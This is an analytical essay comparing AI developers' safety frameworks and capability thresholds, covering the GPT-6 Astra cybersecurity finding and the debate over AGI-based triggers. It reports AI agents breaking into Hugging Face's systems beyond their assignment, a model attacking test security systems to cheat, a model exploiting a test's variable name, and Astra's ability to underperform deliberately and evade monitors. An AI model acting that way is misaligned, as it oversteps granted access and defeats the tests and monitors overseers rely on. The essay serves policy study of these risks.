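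The 0.75 came from discussions inside the company and a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI admits that it was difficult to set. The tests can also have flaws. In an older one, the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some intermediate versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because the name of a variable in the test software included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test, partly for this reason.

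A mistake like that makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Testing too rarely can make a model look safer than it is, since it may acquire an ability between assessments. To guard against this, Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, and models typically gain 10 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 68 would give the company at least one assessment's warning. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind studies it more closely and draws up a response plan. If it concludes that the model is still far from the dangerous level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

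Someone must then decide whether the model has the ability. Test scores help, but they are rarely enough on their own. OpenAI calls its pass marks "indicative", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

If a developer judges that a model has reached a threshold, it applies the required measures and must then judge whether they are good enough. At its higher thresholds, Google DeepMind supports this second judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company could be too lenient at this stage even if it was strict at the first, for example by readily admitting that a model can help build weapons but accepting a filter that a determined user could get around in an afternoon.

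Finally, the developer publishes some of its reasoning. When OpenAI releases a major model, it issues a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, each covering all its publicly available models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent testing and a section on whether the model might notice that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

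### When the measures are due, and who decides

The frameworks differ most in when they require safeguards. A developer could require them before it continues training a model, before its own staff use it, or only before customers use it.

**OpenAI** tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, its name for automated AI research. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could open a new one. High capability generally requires safeguards before release. Critical capability also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. If OpenAI hasn't yet specified adequate safeguards for Critical capability, under the guidelines it should halt further development until it has. These definitions still applied when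 OpenAI assessed Astra.

**Anthropic** has thresholds for four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has none for cyberattacks. For each threshold, its policy lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. These can differ widely. Anthropic thinks that developers whose models can help design new biological weapons probably need security that could stop even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons, applied to a wider range of requests. These protections include filters that block dangerous conversations, and also payments to people who find ways around the filters.

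Anthropic introduced this split in February 2026. It argues that if one developer pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. It therefore says it "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Most of Anthropic's deadlines are for analysing a model's risks rather than for getting permission to use it. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish a risk analysis. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Staff may therefore use the model for weeks before outsiders read about it.

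Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors, learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it in advance only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

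**Google DeepMind** uses critical capability levels for abilities that could lead to severe harm. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. In April 2026 it added two tracked capability levels for harm that would be "significant" but not severe. One covers weaker help with weapons of mass destruction, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second level when it understands its own circumstances and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control". The company must then periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including when its own staff use the model for sensitive work. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

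Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release, although it can exempt small trials with trusted testers. For abilities that people might misuse, such as hacking, it requires safeguards on use only when outsiders get access. A model as good at hacking as Astra could therefore be trained and used internally without them, but the company would still have to protect the model's weights from theft. For automated research and misalignment, it also requires safeguards before high-risk internal use, such as letting a model do AI research or build security systems.

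Under its framework, Google DeepMind can judge that releasing a model would add little risk if competitors' similar models are already public and poorly protected. The framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming a committee or an officer. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the tracked levels an improvement but the new governance section thin.

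| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | High and Critical | One threshold for each of four dangers | Tracked and critical |
| During development | Safeguards at Critical | Delay required only in certain competitive situations | Security for the model's weights |
| Before or during internal use | Safeguards at Critical, and for large-scale use at High in cybersecurity | Published analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Safeguards for high-risk uses, at the research and misalignment levels |
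| At release | Safeguards at High and Critical | Planned safeguards for weapons; published analysis of significantly more capable models | Safeguards at every level reached |
| Final decision | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed governance function |

OpenAI's rules apply earliest in development, which matters especially for hacking because a model that can break out of its test environment may do damage before any customer has used it.

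### The thresholds for automated AI research

Developers worry about automated AI research partly because it could quickly produce all the other dangerous capabilities. A company with thousands of AI systems doing research around the clock might go from a model that can't help with weapons to one that can before anyone had prepared the safeguards. All three companies have thresholds for automated AI research, but the thresholds describe different events.

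| Threshold | Key wording | Speed-up | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Equivalent to giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | None given | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | "A superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time | 5 times, for several months | Progress in 2024 | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
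| Anthropic | Able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | 2 times | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate, both without much help from AI | Security projects, logging, alignment assessments and published reports |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI's help | None given | "Historical rates" | Security level 3 |
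| Google DeepMind, automation | Able to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities | None given | None given | Security level 4, if the whole field adopts it |

OpenAI's High level is by far the easiest to reach because it requires only a very good assistant. The other thresholds require AI either to replace researchers or to change the pace of the whole field.

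The difference between doubling the rate of AI progress and speeding it up fivefold is larger than it sounds, because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. OpenAI's fivefold rate would fit five years into one, for a gain of about 59,000 times. OpenAI requires this pace to last only several months, but its speed test is still far more demanding than Anthropic's. OpenAI gives the example of advancing from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models, in four weeks.

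Whether a model meets a threshold can also depend on its cost. A model that could do the work of an entire research staff at three times the staff's cost would meet Anthropic's threshold, which allows AI to cost up to five times as much as people. It would probably not meet Google DeepMind's automation level, which requires roughly comparable costs. OpenAI's wording doesn't mention cost.

Anthropic has had trouble defining its speed test. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. In April, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, when it meant doubling the rate of AI progress. The two differ because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. The current wording drops the calendar years. It compares progress with the rate Anthropic would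 expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest rate Anthropic has observed under that condition over at least three generations of models.

In July Anthropic decided that its speed test would not be met if AI made research much more productive but a slowdown in the supply of new chips kept the overall pace of progress the same. AI would then be responsible for a large share of progress, but Anthropic reasons that the two effects might continue to cancel out, whereas the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. Google DeepMind's acceleration level wouldn't apply in this case either. OpenAI's High level might, because it measures how much AI helps researchers rather than how fast the field moves.

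#### What a crossing would require

The security levels in Google DeepMind's framework come from a scale for protecting model weights published by RAND, a research organisation. A company at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs and most disloyal employees, and a company at level 4 should be able to stop most operations by capable governments. For fully automated research, Google DeepMind thinks the benefits of level 4 outweigh the harm to innovation, but only if other developers adopt it too. A model at either research level would also need a safety case before release or high-risk internal use.

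Anthropic's measures are broader. It would run ambitious security projects. It would also keep central logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It would systematically examine its models' tendencies, including by looking at their internal workings. Anthropic can start these measures before the threshold is reached, and it had launched the security projects by April 2026. Outside review of its Risk Reports becomes compulsory if the published version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the risk for themselves.

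These plans are less binding than they look. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that at the automated research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. But Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals and "not hard commitments".

Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. If it then lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it must delay its work until it has one or loses its lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level has strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match those measures, delaying if necessary.

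This is almost the reverse of OpenAI's charter pledge, which applies only when a rival is ahead. The danger may be greatest if Anthropic is level with one careless competitor, but neither condition would hold in that case, and the policy would not require Anthropic to wait. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

#### Has any model crossed?

OpenAI tested whether Astra could find and fix 41 real bugs in its research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which OpenAI says is below its indicative mark for High capability. Astra also did better than its predecessor at speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI cautions that the training result doesn't show that Astra can design and run training at the frontier.

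In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced this threshold with the current, higher one. Under the new threshold, it found that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff and judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to be well below the capability of its human researchers and engineers. These findings are more confident than the February one partly because it is easier to show that a model can't replace a whole research department than that it can't replace a new recruit.

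Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of its research levels, but the company has since released Gemini 4.

One advantage of automated research as a threshold is that the developer can observe it directly. With hacking or biology, outsiders may try harder than the company's testers to get dangerous help from a model. But Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does itself. If its own researchers aren't getting much faster, that is good evidence that the model can't yet speed them up much. Outsiders can't easily check this, however, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

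### GPT-6 Astra: from warning to release

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold is the fullest example of a developer's own rule taking effect. Its framework classifies a model as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

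During an earlier test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it isolated its training systems more thoroughly and expanded monitoring.

#### The August warning

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted on this possibility although it had not yet found that Astra met the threshold. This gave it a safety margin like the one Google DeepMind tries to build in with alert thresholds.

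OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, encrypted its weights and moved testing into isolated environments. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The automated systems it used read the model's chain of thought and could call in security staff. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

The pause was partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher standards for the environments where they would run. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold when it published its findings on 1 September.

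#### The evidence for the finding

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a web browser into working attacks. OpenAI gave this result little weight because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

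The most direct evidence came from experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and the goal of breaking in. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public one. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate experiment, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a way to take full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

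Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. On Irregular's test of finding and exploiting flaws in real products, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The two sets of results may differ because the tests used different targets, or because they gave the model different tools and amounts of time.

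The definition refers to "many" well-defended systems, and the successful attacks that OpenAI's experts described involved one browser and one operating system. A company that wanted to avoid meeting the threshold could have argued that two systems aren't many, or pointed to Irregular's results. OpenAI instead concluded from the evidence as a whole that Astra met the threshold, so in this case the vague wording didn't prevent a finding that went against the company's interests.

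#### The safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: criminals using Astra to attack others, and Astra causing damage without anyone asking it to.

To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In tests using such prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still get past the model, OpenAI added separate systems to detect and block harmful conversations. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from users OpenAI considers high-risk.

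To guard against misbehaviour by the model, OpenAI required versions of Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use them, and restricted their use for an initial period afterwards. It also ran tests based on the Hugging Face incident, giving models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks in an environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to its system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

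OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers. When customers let Astra use tools, automated systems check its reasoning and actions, and can stop it if it seems to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI warned that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. After the usual internal review, OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

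#### The staged release

Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. The public version refuses advanced hacking work, but OpenAI planned to extend access from the first testers to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This arrangement reflects a problem peculiar to cybersecurity: the people who repair flaws need much the same help as the people who exploit them. Withholding the ability from everyone would have protected the public from Astra but left defenders without a tool for finding flaws that other models might soon find.

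All such thresholds depend on tests of what a model can do. OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI saw this mainly when it had told the model to behave that way, and its other tests suggested that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a later model that hid its abilities without being told to could score below a threshold it had already crossed, and the required safeguards would not take effect.

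## Should safety measures depend on AGI or on narrower abilities?

OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards because Astra was good at hacking, and would have had to even if Astra had been bad at everything else. Some people think rules based on a single ability miss the worst dangers, which they expect to come from AI that is broadly capable and acts on its own. They want the strictest measures to depend on AGI, or on something close to it.

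### Arguments for an AGI trigger

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that autonomy, generality and intelligence are most dangerous in combination. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive, and GPT-4 could discuss almost anything but needed a person to direct it. A system with all three properties could replace people outright. Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, expects two dangers. People might lose control of AI that acts independently and keeps improving itself, or the few companies that run such systems might absorb much of the economy and leave most people with little power, even if the AI did what its owners wanted.

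Breadth matters for the second danger because power usually depends on cooperation. A would-be dictator needs officials, engineers, accountants and censors, and any of them may refuse. AI that could do all these jobs would remove the need to persuade anyone, while AI that could replace only the censors would change little.

A list of specific dangers can also be incomplete. Musheno writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. This is a sensible test, but developers can apply it only to paths they have thought of. They also change their minds about which paths matter. In January 2025 OpenAI rated its o3-mini model in four areas, including persuasion and model autonomy. By April, neither was among the three areas it tracked.

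OpenAI's list is also limited because OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A gradual transfer of power to a few companies might cause neither, so it could be very serious and still not qualify for the list.

AGI is probably easier to explain to voters than OpenAI's hacking threshold, which refers to "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". On the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says the proposal shows he believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy.

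Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, suspects that companies avoid the term "AGI" to escape regulation. In *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, Goldman (2025) asked him about Altman's remark that the term wasn't very useful. Tegmark said the motive was to avoid regulation while building more and more powerful models, rather than scientific humility. He compared the remark to a cocaine salesman saying it's unclear whether cocaine is really a drug.

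Altman may have had other reasons. GPT-5 had just disappointed people who expected a breakthrough, and Goldman describes growing signs that talk of AGI had raised expectations the technology couldn't meet. A year later, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", which would have been unwise if OpenAI's main fear was regulation. But Tegmark is right that if a law's requirements depended on AGI, companies would gain from keeping the word unclear.

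Tegmark's comparison can support either side. Drug laws list cocaine by name, so a dealer gains nothing by arguing about the word "drug". Similarly, a company can't escape a threshold for hacking ability by calling AGI vague. But chemists got around the lists by inventing new drugs. In 2016 the United Kingdom responded by banning the supply of psychoactive substances in general, with exceptions for alcohol, caffeine and a few others.

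### Arguments against it

An AGI trigger would work best if AI improved evenly. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out that if AI had advanced smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions of AGI at roughly the same time. Because its abilities are uneven, it may meet them at very different times. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, while others said it was still a decade or more away. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* observes that people also tend to raise the standard each time AI meets it. If a safety rule applied only once people agreed that AGI had arrived, it might never take effect.

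Because progress is uneven, a dangerous ability can also arrive well before AGI. Astra met OpenAI's hacking threshold by 1 September 2026. Two months later, Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, if "most economically valuable work" means more than half of it. Safeguards that depended on that definition would have come too late for Astra's hacking ability.

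Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, go further and deny that AI will suddenly become impossible to control at any point. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which undeniably worked once it had exploded and changed world politics immediately. AGI would have no such moment, because its effects depend on how people use it afterwards. They conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, which would be too late for a rule meant to prevent harm.

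Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which depends on what people let it do. They say Amodei's description of powerful AI mixes the two. Proving an unsolved theorem is a capability, but an AI can order materials or direct experiments only if somebody gives it access. They believe people can withhold that access however capable AI becomes, and that businesses will have strong reasons to do so. On this view, rules about how much access an AI gets would do more good than rules that depend on whether it is AGI.

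The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this view. Axios reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents took part, looking for answers to their assignment. Nobody had given them access to Hugging Face's systems. An AI that can hack can take power that people meant to withhold, so people can't always control its power without limiting its capability. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because businesses adopt new technology slowly, but an attacker can use the technology before most businesses do.

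OpenAI also treats AGI as one point in a series, but its reason is that developers can learn from each release how to make the next one safer. Even so, OpenAI said in 2025 that it might limit a risky system to trusted users, as it later did with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

The chance to learn from experience is a good reason not to save every precaution for AGI, but developers still need thresholds, because risk that grows gradually can still reach a point that requires action. Learning from experience also requires early failures to be small enough to recover from. OpenAI seems to accept that some stages of AI development are more dangerous than others. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raises the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better versions of itself.

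A single threshold also depends heavily on how a few words are interpreted. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is close to the usual definition of AGI, so anyone who thinks AGI has arrived could argue that it covers models already on sale. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", so companies would fight hard over the meaning of "broad". Meanwhile, President Trump says he will call all AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

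Roll Call reports that, besides using a broad definition, the bill would ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as an AI system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify its own functions. These are much closer to the thresholds in developers' frameworks than the broad definition is.

### Two test cases

A model might be able to break into well-defended computers but not plan a holiday or write a decent letter. Under a hacking threshold, its developer would have to restrict access and watch for attacks, but an AGI threshold would require nothing of the developer, even if the model could shut down many hospitals.

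Real models are less lopsided, but the most dangerous one needn't have the highest general score. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, according to the Dukakis Institute. A rule that required safeguards at 63 would have applied to Fable 5.1 but not to Astra, although OpenAI had found Astra's hacking ability to be critical. Fable 5.1 may be just as good at hacking, but Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks that would show whether it is.

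The opposite case is a broadly capable model that crosses no named threshold. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, came close to this. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI, while the commentator Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged AGI". OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determined that o3 didn't reach the High level in any of the three areas it tracked. An AGI trigger based on Cowen's judgment would have brought in the strictest measures. That now looks like a false alarm, since o3 was far weaker than the models people use today.

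A stronger model of this kind would be harder to dismiss. Suppose it does accounting, law, sales and management as well as a competent professional and can work alone for a month, but falls just short of every threshold for weapons, hacking and AI research. Its owner runs 100,000 copies. A copy might not have the technical skill to break into a hospital's network, but it might be able to phone an employee, pretend to be from the IT department and ask for a password. Separate tests of hacking and persuasion could both miss this ability.

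A well-written capability threshold might not. One of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical hacking ability concerns whole attacks, so it could cover a new method that relied partly on deception. But nothing in OpenAI's framework would apply if the owner used the copies to replace most of the staff of a government ministry and make it obey him.

Under many definitions, an AGI trigger would apply to this office-running model, but that alone would not determine which safety measures to use. A filter that blocks questions about viruses would be useless here, but limits on what the copies may do without human approval might help, and so might an outside check on the owner. Capability thresholds make it easier to choose the right measure because the developer sets each one with a particular harm in mind.

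### Between AGI and a list of dangers

One compromise is to use automated AI research as a stand-in for AGI. A model that could replace a research department would have to plan, use judgement and work alone, so it would probably be capable of much else. It could also make every other danger arrive sooner. Toner lists fully automated research among several concrete milestones that could replace AGI in discussions of when AI will change the world. Another is self-sufficient AI, which wouldn't need people to supply its energy or chips. Self-sufficiency would be a poor trigger for safeguards, because by then AI could manage without the people meant to apply them.

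Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up research without limit, since experiments still need data, computing power and contact with the real world. But they want early warning of recursive self-improvement, and they say definitions of AGI don't provide it, because either AGI or self-improvement could arrive long before the other.

A threshold for automated research would fail as a substitute in both test cases. Astra reached the Critical level for hacking while its score on fixing research bugs was still below OpenAI's indicative mark for High. The model that runs an office might be mediocre at research. A research threshold can warn developers that new dangers may soon arrive faster, but they would still need thresholds for the dangers themselves.

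Another compromise is to set thresholds for combinations of abilities. *My rough categorization of AI risk types* (2023) argues for this because AI needs both general knowledge and agency to pose an existential risk, and a powerful but narrow agent needn't be dangerous. Aguirre proposes a detailed scheme that counts how many of his three properties a system has to a "strong" degree.

| Tier | System | Required for training | Required for release |
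|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter safety case, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
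| 4 | Also above a limit on computing power | Banned until countries agree to lift the limit | Banned on the same terms |

The office-running model would be in tier 3, so its developer would need approval before training it. If the narrow hacking model could work alone, it would be in tier 2 and would need an audit before release. It would need only registration during training, although OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards for such a model at that stage.

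Aguirre's scheme is weaker on misuse, which doesn't require autonomy. A narrow program that designed dangerous proteins as well as an expert could be in tier 1, which has no requirements for training. The scheme also puts strict requirements on some harmless systems. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays board and video games, would need registration and independent audits, because Aguirre gives it as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence.

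A 2025 US Senate bill also focuses on a combination of abilities. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill's evaluation programme would have to assess systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition in most areas, and potentially modify themselves to get around human control. If safeguards were required only once a system met all three conditions, their timing would depend on whichever ability came last.

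Aguirre's tiers also increase requirements in steps, which suits gradual progress better than a single threshold does. A false alarm at tier 2 would subject a developer to an audit rather than take away its product, so a regulator could reasonably set the lower thresholds early, and companies would have less reason to dispute them.

The steps could also be based on how long a model can work alone. A rule might require complete logs once a model can handle a day's work, constant monitoring at a week and outside approval at a month. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, developers would have seven or eight months to prepare between steps, or less if a single new model jumped two steps.

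A rule like this would apply to the office-running model, but the narrow hacking model might never get past the first step if it could do only short tasks. The rule would therefore need separate thresholds for hacking and weapons, and it would require safeguards as soon as a model met any of them. It would then cover both models, though developers would have to run more tests and would have more thresholds to argue about.

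## How much discretion do self-defined thresholds leave developers?

Whenever a developer with separate thresholds for hacking, weapons and research builds a stronger model, it has to judge whether the model crosses each one. Critics of self-defined thresholds point out that the developer gains from releasing the model and also controls every step that could delay the release. It writes the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result, grants exceptions and can rewrite the rule.

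The critique holds even if everyone is honest. Suppose safeguards take effect on time only if a company is strict enough at all five steps, and a careful company manages this 90% of the time at each step. If the steps are independent, all five go well about 59% of the time. If commercial pressure lowers the figure to 80% at each step, without anyone doing anything that looks outrageous, the chance that all five go well falls to about 33%.

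### Wording the threshold

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For large-scale internal use, that level calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, such as one that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

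OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, although it called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for extended periods. It stated this condition in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, and said that the model hadn't shown such autonomy.

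Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This objection is harder to answer because it holds whichever reading is right. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that loses track of its work after an hour has fewer chances to do harm unnoticed. But a company that clarifies a rule on the day it applies can choose the reading that restricts it least.

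OpenAI's reading caused it trouble five months later, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), they worked by themselves for days. If so, they seem to have had the autonomy that OpenAI had made a condition in February. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were.

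Several experts also told Nolan that the break-in appeared to meet the definition of Critical hacking ability, a level at which OpenAI's framework can require a halt to development. When asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI didn't say. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

Johnston thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading, but he saw room for dispute. The definition requires attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws the agents exploited may not have included the most severe, those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core. Because the definition is vague, OpenAI was free to say nothing about these models in July and to make a burdensome finding about Astra in September.

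### Designing the test

OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that this evidence couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The lack of a good test helped OpenAI, because the extra safeguards applied only if the model was capable of long-range autonomy.

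OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability had reached its High level, but it applied the safeguards against misuse because it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, in which models solve professional hacking puzzles, exploit real flaws in web applications and attack a simulated company network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI considers this necessary but not sufficient for the High level, because the simulated networks are tidier than real ones and have no defenders who might notice an attack.

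So OpenAI resolved one doubt about the model strictly, which led to protections against misuse by outsiders, and another leniently, which spared the company some restrictions on its own use of the model. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if a company finds it easier to restrict its customers than its researchers.

The pass marks also leave room for judgement. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the hacking puzzles, and scored 90% on the web applications, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough to count as High. With scores this close, moving a pass mark by a few points could change a model's classification.

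Anthropic has documented some problems with its own tests. In October 2024, after a year under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, it reported four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It completed one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy with others, without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.
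- One set of tests wasn't designed to establish the required safety margin, which was supposed to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model.

The third lapse was probably the most serious, because such tests can make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic responded by tracking the gaps systematically. For the other three lapses, it changed or clarified the rules, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed margin.

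Anthropic broke its own rules, judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk, and relaxed some of the rules. But outsiders know about the lapses because Anthropic published them, and it had plausible reasons for the changes. The three-month deadline had led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly, and nobody could yet estimate a sixfold margin with confidence. Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a history of the changes).

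### Reading the result

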